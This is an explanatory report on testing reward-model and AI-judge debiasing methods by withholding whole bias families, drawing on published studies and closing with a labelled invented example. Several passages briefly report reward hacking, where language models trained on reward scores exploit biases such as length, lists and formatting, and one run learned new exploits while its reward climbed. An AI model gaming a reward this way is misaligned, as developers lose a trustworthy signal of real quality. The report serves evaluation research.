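# Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation for reward model debiasing methods

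## Reward model biases and three ways to hold out test data

Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation tests debiasing methods, which are changes to a reward model or an AI judge meant to stop features such as length or flattery from counting as quality. Developers withhold one whole family of biases while they build the method, test the finished method on that family, and repeat the process until they have withheld each family once. Each round is called a fold. Developers otherwise mostly test a debiasing method on the biases they built it to remove, and a good result on those biases doesn't show how the method affects others.

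### How a score comes to reward length

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data are preference pairs: for a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a person (or another model) chose, and a response y⁻ that lost. The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that y⁺ wins. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

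where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes this as essentially a binary classification task. A gap of zero costs 0.69, a gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. The formula has no term for the reason why y⁺ won.

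Like a reward model, an AI judge evaluates responses. It is a language model that reads them and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls judges that write verdicts generative judges, and calls reward models, which return a number, discriminative judges. The distinction matters for bias because a generative judge usually sees both responses, in some order, while a reward model scores each response alone.

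Suppose someone asks how to get a stripped screw out of a wall. One answer gives a single trick in 40 words. Another gives three tricks and a warning about drill bits in 120 words, and the annotator picks it because it is more useful. Training raises the second answer's score relative to the first, and the reward model could learn to reward any feature on which the two differ, including word count. If many pairs look like this one, a scorer that only counted words would predict annotators' choices better than chance.

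In many preference pairs, the preferred response is the longer one. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) reports word counts for several preference datasets. In about 50,000 human-labelled comparisons from the LMSYS Arena, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 did the labelling, the averages were 325 and 239. Some of that gap is presumably legitimate, since longer answers often contain more, but longer answers that contain nothing more get credit too.

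A language model trained on the score will find such answers. Reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the score, and so does best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Adding words or bullet points is much easier than being right more often. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with lists. They first trained a reward model on data with every example containing a list removed. It showed almost no preference between the same response with and without a list, scoring the list version higher 51.0% of the time. When they mixed in pairs in which the list version won, making up just 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 77.5%. They then trained Llama-3-8B on the scores of several such reward models, some with more injected pairs. In every case its responses contained more lists and bold text than before, even when the reward model had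 received no injected pairs.

### Five families of bias

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) defines these biases as "consistent and undesirable preferences", which distinguishes them from errors. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, a judge makes an error if it accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it cannot do the arithmetic. It has a bias if its verdict changes systematically with something irrelevant while the quality of the answers stays fixed. A bias family is a group of related irrelevant features that a developer treats as one unit when withholding data. Five families recur in the literature. The length and sycophancy examples below come from Zhou and colleagues, who repeatedly use the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger.

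| Family | What gains the advantage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words with no more substance | "After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater" beats "0.9 > 0.11" |
| List formatting | Bullets, numbering and similar layout | Three reasons score higher as bullets than as a sentence |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user, or flattery | The user believes 0.11 is larger, and "You are absolutely correct" beats a correction |
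| Position | A place in the order | The judge picks whichever answer stands first, and its pick changes when the two swap places |
| Self-preference | The judge's own output | A GPT-4 judge favours the answer that GPT-4 wrote |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) already described three of the five, under the names position, verbosity and self-enhancement bias.

Position bias and self-preference don't apply straightforwardly to reward models. Zhou and colleagues mark position as not applicable to models that score one response at a time. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it by putting several answer options in a single text, and found deviations of 2 to 28% depending on the position of the correct option. A reward model also writes no responses of its own to favour, so the nearest equivalent to self-preference is a preference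 for the style of particular language models. To measure this, Fein and colleagues correlated the reward with how probable a response is under one language model compared with a panel of others. The correlations averaged around 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

Recent reward models and AI judges still show these biases. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on questions that each model ranked correctly when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 across five AI judges, mostly in favour of markdown over plain prose, compared with a position bias of at most 0.04.

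Several of the newer reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues have the opposite bias and penalise long answers, apparently because their makers overcorrected for length when curating the training data. A debiasing method can therefore fail by correcting too much, even for a bias as well known as length.

### What a developer can keep back

A serious test of a debiasing method holds out one of three things: new examples of a known bias, a new dataset or subject area with the same bias, or a whole bias family. Fein and colleagues' length correction shows how much these tests differ.

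The debiasing method uses grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset, each paired with a concise correct answer and a verbose correct one. The difference between the reward model's average internal activations on the two groups, scaled to length one, gives a direction p associated with verbosity. For any new response, the method replaces the activation h with h − (p·h)p and computes the reward from the result, without retraining the model.

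The correction works on new examples, in this case maths problems that were not used to find p. On held-out GSM8K questions with 64 candidate answers each, the average size of the within-question correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007 across the five reward models. This rules out a correction that fits only the examples used to build it, but little else.

Testing on a new dataset shows whether the network represents verbosity in maths answers the same way as verbosity in chat or safety prompts. Fein and colleagues applied the maths-derived direction to RewardBench 2, a mixed benchmark. For an older reward model that simply favoured longer answers, the correlation between length and reward dropped from 0.611 to 0.067. For one of the models that had overshot, it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, which they count as a success because that model had been scoring long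 answers too low. The same section of their paper, on out-of-distribution performance, also reports a test on AlpacaEval prompts. For that test they computed a new direction from 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested it on 512 others, so it holds out examples but not a dataset. They explain that the choice of dataset for building the direction matters in open-ended settings.

Withholding a whole family tests whether removing a reward model's length direction also stops it from favouring lists or agreement with the user. There is no particular reason to expect this, because the method needs a separate direction for each bias, and sycophancy was hard to reduce even with the direction computed for it. Fein and colleagues call the method "extensible to new biases", which is true in the sense that a developer who already knows about a bias can build another direction.

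One study has results at all three levels, but for a language model answering two-option questions, not a reward model. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on exam questions that included a made-up claim about what most people choose ("90% of people choose X"). The claim pointed to the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, so following it did no better than chance. Training used only this bandwagon cue and only questions from maths, physics, law and chemistry. They tested the model on new questions from those subjects and on questions from biology, computer science, economics and health, with the bandwagon cue and with three other kinds of bias. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training when the cue works against the right answer.

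| Bias in the test question | Used in training | Same subjects | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim | Yes | 63.3 → 68.7 | 70.1 → 83.3 |
| Expert claim | No | 60.5 → 74.0 | 73.1 → 75.6 |
| Irrelevant information | No | 45.9 → 73.9 | 45.9 → 85.0 |
| Right answer in second place | No | 41.0 → 63.0 | 47.7 → 40.9 |

A developer who tested only the majority claim would report a modest gain on familiar subjects and a larger one on new subjects, and would miss the bottom right-hand cell, where training made the model worse. The choice of subjects matters most for position, where accuracy rises by 22 points on familiar subjects and falls by about 7 on new ones.

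These numbers are uncertain for three reasons. The same-subject set has only 246 questions, so a figure near 65% has a sampling error of about 6 points either way, which is as large as the 5-point gain on the majority claim. The model also improved on questions with no cue (from 66.2% to 80.8% on the familiar subjects and from 77.0% to 84.4% on the new ones), so part of every gain may come from better question-answering rather than less bias. Finally, the untrained model's accuracy is the same on both question sets, at 45.9% with irrelevant information and 78.8% with helpful cues. Two different sets of questions would rarely agree that closely, so this may be a copying error, in which case the 39-point gain, the most striking in the paper, is measured from the wrong starting point.

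### One vocabulary for three tests

Papers use "held-out" and "generalizes" for all three levels, so a reader has to check the data split to see which level a result belongs to. Fein and colleagues use "generalizes out-of-distribution" for new datasets and, with AlpacaEval, new examples. *SteerRM* (2026), a method that suppresses formatting features inside a reward model, reports results that "suggest generalization across RM architectures and bias types", but its evidence for bias types comes from a single bias other than formatting. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning in Practice* that their debiasing weights "transfer", meaning to other language models. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog holds out whole biases, 5 of 51, but the aim was to teach a model to exploit biases and see whether that behavior spread.

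It is clearer to call a result "in-family" if it was measured on new examples of a family that the developers worked on, whichever dataset the examples come from, and "held-out" only if the family played no part in developing the method.

By that standard, most published debiasing results are in-family. Zhou and colleagues train and test on the same twelve bias types, although they draw the training and test questions from different datasets. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tunes its settings for five bias types jointly, trying 16,807 combinations on 500 benchmark items, so none of the five is held out from tuning. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests a prompt that warns the judge about the same bias the test contains. *BiasScope* (2026) makes the broader criticism that research on judge bias has mostly been limited to known biases.

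### Whether anyone has run it

In leave-one-out cross-validation, a researcher trains a separate model for each data point, using all the other points, and tests it on the one left out. Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation holds out a family of biases instead of a data point. The name does not appear to be in use. As of October 2026, four searches of a preprint archive and two of the open web found no paper that uses it and no study that holds out each bias family in turn for a reward model. Six searches are not many, and someone may well have done the work under another name. The closest match to the wording was *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024), which concerns the original leave-one-out procedure.

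Existing work only partly carries out leave-one-bias-out cross-validation. Wang and colleagues trained on one bias and tested on three others but never rotated the training bias, so their experiment amounts to a single, lopsided fold. The closest example for an actual reward model is a comparison that wasn't planned as a fold. Zhang and colleagues measured format bias in OffsetBias, a reward model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning an existing one on data designed to remove several biases, but not format bias. On 200 pairs of responses identical except for a list, the original model scored the list version higher 68.5% of the time and the debiased model did so 84.0% of the time. For bold text, the rate fell from 95.5% to 77.5% after the same fine-tuning.

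## The case for testing on the biases a method was trained against

Most developers who debias a reward model work from a list of known biases. They measure a bias, remove it, and test the result by measuring it again. They have good reasons to work this way. The biases on the list are still present in recent models, a developer can often remove one with a few hundred examples, and anyone who finds a new bias can add it to the list and do the same. Withholding a whole family of biases from training means giving up data about a known bias to learn about one that may not exist.

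### Twelve biases on one scale

JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, measures twelve bias types in the same way. It takes response pairs that people have ranked from HelpSteer3-Preference and adds a feature to each pair that could bias a judge towards the worse response.

| Category | Bias types | How the feature enters |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | A language model rewrites both responses |
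| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | A sentence appears around the unchanged responses |
| Presentation | Position | The worse response moves to first place |
| Diversity | Gender, race | The better response gains a prefix such as "I am a woman" |

Here, beauty means attractive formatting, and concreteness means a show of numbers and technical terms. To test for superficial reflection, the benchmark inserts a phrase about waiting and thinking again between the two responses, so the second looks like a considered correction of the first.

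For the seven superficial types, Zhou and colleagues used Gemini-2.0-Flash to weaken or remove the feature in the better response and add it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. Because rewriting can change which response is better, they had Gemini-2.5-Pro judge the rewritten pairs and discarded those where its ranking no longer matched the human one. They did the same for gender and race. Of 500 pairs per type, between 291 and 397 remained. Two PhD students checked a sample of 100 rewritten pairs and found the intended feature in 95% of them and the original quality order in 97%.

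The score is the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR):

BSR = (verdicts correct before injection and wrong after it) ÷ (verdicts correct before injection).

If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, then gets 12 of those 80 wrong after the feature is added, its BSR is 15%. The 20 pairs it got wrong from the start don't count, so the BSR excludes errors that the feature didn't cause.

Across 18 judges, overall BSR ran from 10.2% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, which was fine-tuned specifically for judging. The seven reward models fell between 11.4% and 26.6%. None of the 18 is a frontier model of 2026. Length, position and beauty were the most persistent biases, although they are among the longest-studied. Length alone overturned 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts. Accuracy on the original pairs would not have revealed differences like these. Two reward models built on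 Llama-3.1-8B were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of those pairs but had BSRs of 23.3% and 11.4%.

BSR counts flips in only one direction, so low values are hard to interpret. Rewriting a response will flip some close verdicts whichever feature is changed. For the reward model with a BSR of 11.4%, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). A BSR of around 11% may therefore reflect little bias, and zero is probably not a realistic target.

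### Training on the same types

Zhou and colleagues then trained judges against the same list. They took prompts and ranked responses from a different dataset, GRAM-fine-tuning-65K, and asked GPT-4o to write additional losing responses that each contained a subtle mistake and strongly displayed one of the features. GPT-4o also checked that the original winner was still the best response, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of cases that failed. Because the same model wrote and checked the data, they repeated the check with a Qwen model, which agreed in 83.7% of cases.

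The reward model in the main experiment is a version of Qwen2.5-7B. Its baseline uses a hinge loss on ordinary preference pairs:

loss = max(0, 1 − (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))).

This penalises the model until the winner leads by at least one point and then stops. The debiased version uses a contrastive loss, in which the winner competes with every loser at once, including the responses ỹᵢ that GPT-4o wrote:

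loss = −log [ exp(r(x, y⁺)/τ) ÷ (exp(r(x, y⁺)/τ) + exp(r(x, y⁻)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(r(x, ỹᵢ)/τ)) ].

The temperature τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring losers. A confident, well-formatted wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the winner adds a lot to the denominator, so training pushes its score down.

BSR fell from 33.3% to 12.2%. Because the two models differ in both loss and data, Zhou and colleagues also trained the other two combinations.

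| Loss | BSR without bias data | BSR with bias data |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| Contrastive | 30.4% | 12.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the data, which lowers BSR by 18 or 19 points under either loss. The contrastive loss lowers it by another 2 or 3 points. The same recipe reduced the BSR of a Llama-3.1-8B reward model from 31.2% to 9.3%.

The loss in general ability was small. The Qwen model's agreement with human or reference labels rose slightly on three general benchmarks (on RewardBench, for example, from 89.9% to 90.6%) but fell on JudgeBench from 60.9% to 58.3%. It also became more accurate on injected pairs than on the originals, which is a little suspicious.

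Zhou and colleagues compared their debiased AI judge with a bias-agnostic control, the same model trained in the same way but without bias data. This control is useful because ordinary training may also reduce a judge's bias. The untrained judge had a BSR of 26.9%, the control 20.7% and the debiased judge 10.8%, so ordinary training accounts for more than a third of the drop. One biased pair for every four ordinary ones was enough to train the debiased judge. Raising the ratio to one for one did not lower the BSR, which was 11.9%, and cut agreement on RMB, a general benchmark, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

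The test uses a new dataset, and different language models wrote the biased text for training and for testing. Position bias and the two context types need a judge that sees both responses, so only nine of the twelve types apply to a reward model. The training data covered all nine, so the drop from 33.3% to 12.2% is an in-family result, measured on types of bias the method was trained against.

### Subtracting a direction

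Retraining a reward model for every new bias on the list would take a lot of compute. Fein and colleagues' linear-probe method avoids this retraining. Their length correction, described in the previous section, is one instance of a general procedure.

The developer first writes pairs of responses that differ in one feature. For uncertainty, one version says "The answer is 12" and the other opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The developer runs the reward model on both and records the last-layer activations at the last token, just before the network turns them into a score. The direction p comes from the difference between the two versions' average activations, as it did for length. Averaging over a few hundred pairs cancels most of the effect of the questions' and answers' subject matter.

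If the final scoring step is linear, with weights w, then removing p from an activation h changes the score from w·h to

w·h − (p·h)(w·p).

Here p·h measures how much of the feature the response has, and w·p measures how much the reward model rewards it. If p·h = 3 and w·p = 0.5, the response loses 1.5 points. If the model penalises the feature, w·p is negative and the response gains points, so the formula corrects a bias in either direction. To correct several biases at once, the developer first makes their directions perpendicular so that the method doesn't subtract any shared part twice.

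Fein and colleagues built the direction from 500 examples for most datasets. For each of four of their five reward models, the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the model preferred a correct maths answer to an incorrect one, before and after the correction. The concise answers averaged about 170 words, the incorrect answers about 180, and the verbose answers 477.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
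|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The middle two rows show the result a developer would hope for. Both models had been penalising correct answers for being long, and the correction restored most of the lost accuracy without affecting the concise cases. DeBERTa, the oldest of the models, lost 37 points on verbose answers because it had been scoring them highly for their length and could not judge the maths. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

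The best evidence for the method comes from its results on the bias against uncertainty. Before correction, adding the hedging phrase to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and the models penalized hedging whether or not they could answer the question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly and 98.6% when it had not. After correction, those figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The model now preferred direct answers mainly when it had ranked the options correctly, a distinction that the bias had almost completely hidden.

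The length and uncertainty directions also had an effect on RewardBench 2, which was not used to construct them. The uncertainty correction changed the preferred response in 257 cases, and GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in the newly preferred responses at 3.29 on a ten-point scale, against 2.40 for those they replaced. This confirms that the direction picks up hedging in other kinds of text, but not that the more hesitant response should have been preferred. The combined corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, which Fein and colleagues count as no meaningful loss because they had allowed for a drop of up to 5 points. That standard is lenient, since the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard is also about 5 points.

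Testing on a known bias also lets a developer check whether their measure of bias suits how the reward model will be used. Best-of-N selection, for example, compares only responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested a rival length correction that cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. Within prompts, the average correlation was still 0.116 in absolute size, against 0.035 for the probe, so a developer who looked only at the pooled figure would have wrongly thought the problem solved.

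The length and uncertainty tests therefore use a new dataset. The researchers measured position bias only on new questions from the datasets they had used to build the directions, and no test in the paper withholds a family.

### Where one direction is not enough

Fein and colleagues divide biases by how well this treatment works on them. Length, uncertainty and position are low-complexity biases, which one direction (or a small set, for position) captures well enough to remove. Sycophancy and a preference for particular language models' style are high-complexity biases, which this treatment doesn't remove.

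Subtracting a sycophancy direction can reduce useful agreement with the user or increase the agreement it was meant to reduce. The researchers built the direction from pairs in which the response either agreed or disagreed with an answer the user had suggested. On the BigBench questions, subtracting it from Skywork-Qwen-8B lowered agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also lowered agreement with right suggestions, on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. A reward model should sometimes accept the user's suggestion, but the direction does not distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

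To check that the split reflects something inside the models, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect each bias from the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so nearly all the information the classifier could use lay along a single direction. For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with an incorrect one. Its initial scores ranged from 0.491 to 0.771 across models, and in most of them there was little information to remove.

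The evidence for style is less clear. In AllenAI-Llama-8B the style classifier fell from 0.659 to 0.536 after one removal, and in Skywork-Llama-8B the position classifier fell from 0.642 to 0.516. The drops are similar, even though position is classed as low-complexity and style as high-complexity. Fein and colleagues call their categories "empirically descriptive", and the split is probably best read as a record of which corrections have worked so far. Even for biases that can be corrected, the right strength of correction varies. In a related experiment on stated confidence, full-strength subtraction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

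### Holding neurons still

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* intervenes on individual neurons instead of a direction. Its method, CIRM, covers five style features that a short program can measure: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words the response has in common with the prompt.

Using 500 pairs from RewardBench, CIRM computes the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and each feature. It selects the k neurons with the highest correlation and the k with the lowest, and stores the median activation of each. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM overwrites those neurons with their medians. Both responses in a comparison then have identical values m* in the neurons most associated with length, and the verdict depends on

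r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*),

which statisticians call a controlled direct effect: the effect of the response on the score with one pathway held fixed. An automatic search chooses k for each bias, trying 100 settings out of 16,807 possible ones. It settled on 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small reward model with 2 billion parameters, and under 0.1% in the larger FsfairX.

The most useful part of the study is its test design, which splits the benchmark, for each feature, into pairs where the better response has more of that feature and pairs where it has less. A reward model biased toward length does well when the better response is longer and badly when it is shorter. A correction that goes too far reverses this pattern, and an overall average can hide both problems.

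For length, CIRM improved accuracy both on pairs where the better response was longer and on pairs where it was shorter, and the paper presents this as escaping the usual trade-off. But the gains are tiny. On pairs where the better response was shorter, FsfairX went from 77.93% to 78.02%, a difference of one or two pairs, since RewardBench has fewer than 3,000 in total. A crude penalty of 0.001 points per character raised accuracy on those pairs to 85.12%. It lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points where the better response was longer, but its overall accuracy was still higher than CIRM's (89.67% against 86.80%). It seems that CIRM avoids the trade-off mostly by changing very little. For paragraph breaks, CIRM made both reward models slightly less accurate on the pairs where that feature is misleading, which the paper attributes to a possible interaction between the five corrections.

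CIRM looks better when its scores are used to train a language model. On a benchmark that adjusts for length, Llama-3-8B won 37.5% of comparisons when trained on preferences labelled by GRM, and 41.9% when GRM used CIRM. With FsfairX as the labeller, CIRM raised the win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. But FsfairX chose the longer response 63% of the time both with and without CIRM, so a reduction in length bias can't explain that gain.

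The researchers excluded the 500 tuning pairs from the RewardBench evaluation, so those results are on new examples. They also tested on a second dataset, RM-Bench, where the better response in each hard pair is the plainer one. On the hard pairs, GRM improved from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. Both evaluations target style features of the kind CIRM was tuned for.

### Penalising what the network knows about a bias

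A direction or a correlation coefficient captures only simple relationships. A reward model that favours medium-length responses over both short and long ones could show no linear correlation with length at all, and still depend on it heavily. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, address this with mutual information, a quantity that is zero only when knowing one variable tells you nothing about another. Their training objective is to maximise

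I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; b),

where b is the bias attribute, for example which response is longer, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Maximising the first term turns out to be equivalent to minimising the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second is too hard to compute exactly, so a small extra network tries to guess b from the reward model's activations. The penalty is the extent to which its guesses fit the true b better than the b of some other pair in the batch. Training alternates between improving the guesser and changing the reward model so that the guesser fails.

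Li and colleagues applied this to length, sycophancy and format and report that it reduced all three. If that result holds, sycophancy may need a more flexible method than a single direction, though the two groups may define sycophancy slightly differently. Their evaluation includes outside benchmarks such as RM-Bench, so it tests generalization to new datasets at most. The method's design rules out a broader test, because the penalty needs a value of b for every training pair.

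### The bias that is on nobody's list

All four methods need the bias to be specified in advance. GPT-4o needs a description of it, the probe needs contrasting pairs, CIRM needs a feature it can count, and the mutual-information penalty needs a label. If a reward model also favours responses that begin by restating the question, a BSR of 12.2% on nine other bias types is no evidence that debiasing removed this preference, or even that it didn't strengthen it. The CIRM paper acknowledges that the method's performance beyond the five chosen features is unclear. Its appendix suggests that the method can reduce list formatting, which was not among the five, but the evidence is a few example responses, which can't settle the question.

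A developer who prefers targeted testing can accept all this and reply that an unlisted bias has to be discovered before anyone can correct it. After that, a few hundred pairs and a subtraction may be enough to correct it without retraining the reward model. A good held-out result also wouldn't change what the developer does next. If a method happened to reduce list bias without ever seeing lists, a sensible developer would still add lists to the training data before releasing the model, so users would get the in-family performance.

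This reply is strong when a new bias is simple and quickly discovered. Fein and colleagues report two biases as new to the study of reward models, one that supports the reply and one that counts against it. The first was position. They built directions for it, and on multiple-choice maths questions the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, although Skywork-Llama-8B's barely changed, going from 7.6 to 7.7. The second was a preference for particular language models' style, which they measured but have no correction for. Both biases were already present in publicly available reward models, including the one at the top of the leaderboard, and further tests for length or sycophancy would not have found either.

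## The case for withholding whole bias families

Nobody can test a debiasing method on a bias that hasn't been described yet. The closest substitute is a known bias family that the developer has withheld, because it is as new to the method as a bias discovered later.

Withholding whole bias families is worthwhile only if unlisted biases are common, and they seem to be. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that answer quality depends on a few attributes, such as factuality and relevance, while the attributes that merely correlate with people's preferences are far more numerous and mostly unknown. This is a modelling assumption, but a recent experiment is consistent with it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that searches for unwanted behaviours in a language model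 as it trains against a reward model, and adds a penalty for each one. As an alternative, the researchers tried correcting the reward model itself by retraining it on new preference pairs. In each pair, the winner triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model, while the loser triggered at least one penalty.

The retrained reward model's average accuracy stayed about the same. A language model trained on the new scores first improved and then declined on MindEval, an outside benchmark, while its reward kept climbing, as before. The penalties in this second run were mostly different from those in the first, so the retraining apparently removed many of the biases it targeted, and the language model learned to exploit others. This is only one retraining of one reward model, but a test on listed biases would miss this kind of failure.

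### Domains and clusters

Researchers in image recognition have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade under the name domain generalization. They train a classifier on pictures from several sources, or domains, and test it on a domain from which it has seen nothing, not even unlabelled pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets this way, hiding each domain in turn and training on the rest. Replace "domain" with "bias family" and this is leave-one-bias-out cross-validation. (Confusingly, they reserve the name "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" for one way of choosing an algorithm's settings, which comes up below.)

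Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that plain training, which pools the domains and minimises the average error, beat the best published results on the standard datasets they compared, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% against 84.5%. When all nine algorithms had the same network and the same tuning effort, none of the eight specialised ones beat plain training's average accuracy by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain their baseline's strong results. They don't claim that the specialised methods can never help. But much of the apparent progress on unseen domains had come from comparisons with weak baselines, and the same could easily happen with unseen biases. A held-out gain means little unless the developer measures it against an ordinary model trained equally well.

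In materials science, Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) came to the idea because their datasets contain many close relatives of a few parent materials. If a random split puts one cuprate superconductor in the training set and its neighbours in the test set, the model can predict the neighbours by reusing the first one's value. Their leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation instead groups the materials by similarity with k-means, withholds one cluster at a time, and predicts it with a model trained on the rest. They repeat this for every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and report the median.

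For the critical temperatures of superconductors, the correlation between a random forest's predictions and the true values fell from 0.87 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.30 when whole clusters were withheld. For the fatigue strength of steel, it fell from 0.99 to 0.24. With every cuprate withheld, the model predicted that YBCO, an exceptionally good superconductor, would be a below-average one. Outside its training clusters, the random forest did worse on the superconductors than a naive model that copies the value of the most similar known material, which reached a correlation of 0.50.

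Testing a length correction on new long answers is like predicting one cuprate's properties from another's. The analogy is limited because Meredig and colleagues used an algorithm to find the clusters, whereas people define the bias families. If they divide the families poorly, a bias closely related to the withheld family can remain in the training data.

### The procedure

For K bias families, the full protocol has five steps.

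1. Fix the families, the test pairs for each family and the measure, for example the BSR, before development starts.
2. For each family k, develop the method on the other K − 1 families. Development includes writing data, choosing the objective and tuning.
3. Freeze the result and test it once on family k.
4. Develop one more model on all K families and test it on new examples of each. This gives the in-family figures.
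5. Train a bias-agnostic control, with ordinary preference pairs in place of the debiasing data, and test it on every family.

The word "once" in step 3 matters because a developer who sees a poor result on lists, adjusts the method and tests again is then using lists for development.

Each family also needs its own prompts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noticed that a standard dataset of rotated digits used the same 1,000 digits at every angle. They regard this as leaking test data, so they divided the digits among the angles instead. If the same maths question appears in the sycophancy training pairs and the length test pairs, a judge may get the test pair right because it has learned the answer.

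Every run should use the same amount of training data. Suppose a developer has 1,500 pairs for each of five families. The all-families model would train on 7,500 pairs and each fold on 6,000, so some of the difference between them would come simply from the fold having fewer pairs. It is better to give every run 6,000 pairs: 1,500 from each of four families in a fold, 1,200 from each of five in the all-families model, and 6,000 extra ordinary pairs in the control. The problem is worse when families differ in size, because the fold that tests the largest family would have the least training data.

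Small systematic shifts of this kind can greatly distort evaluation results. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* shows that withholding a single example moves the average label of the remaining data slightly away from that example's label. On random data, where a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, logistic regression scored 0.23 because its predictions lean towards the average of its training labels. The paper corrects this by also removing an example with the opposite label from the training data, so that every training set has the same average label.

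That remedy doesn't fully carry over to bias families. In length-debiasing data the shorter answer often wins, so withholding those pairs raises the share of training pairs that the longer answer wins. Dropping some pairs won by the longer answer would restore the balance, but it would also correct for length in the one fold that is supposed to have no length correction. A developer can safely equalise the total number of training pairs, but not the balance of the withheld feature.

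Three BSR values for each family then give the results. Write B₀(k) for the control's BSR on family k, B₋ₖ(k) for the BSR of the model developed without family k, and B_all(k) for the BSR of the model developed on all families. Then

held-out gain: Hₖ = B₀(k) − B₋ₖ(k)

in-family gain: Iₖ = B₀(k) − B_all(k)

retention: Rₖ = Hₖ ÷ Iₖ.

For a whole study, retention is the mean held-out gain divided by the mean in-family gain. This report uses the term "retention" for convenience; it is not an established one. A retention of 100% would mean the method works as well on a new family as on one it was trained on, and 0% would mean it gives no gain on new families. The ratio becomes erratic when the in-family gain is small, so both gains should always appear next to it.

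### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. They describe an AI judge, to which all five families apply, and the gains are in BSR points.

| Family | In-family gain | Held-out gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Lists | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Sycophancy | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Position | 10 | −1 | −10% |
| Self-preference | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Mean | 15 | 3 | 20% |

(The 20% is 3 divided by 15. Averaging the five percentages gives 17%, because that gives the small gains on sycophancy and position as much weight as the large one on length.)

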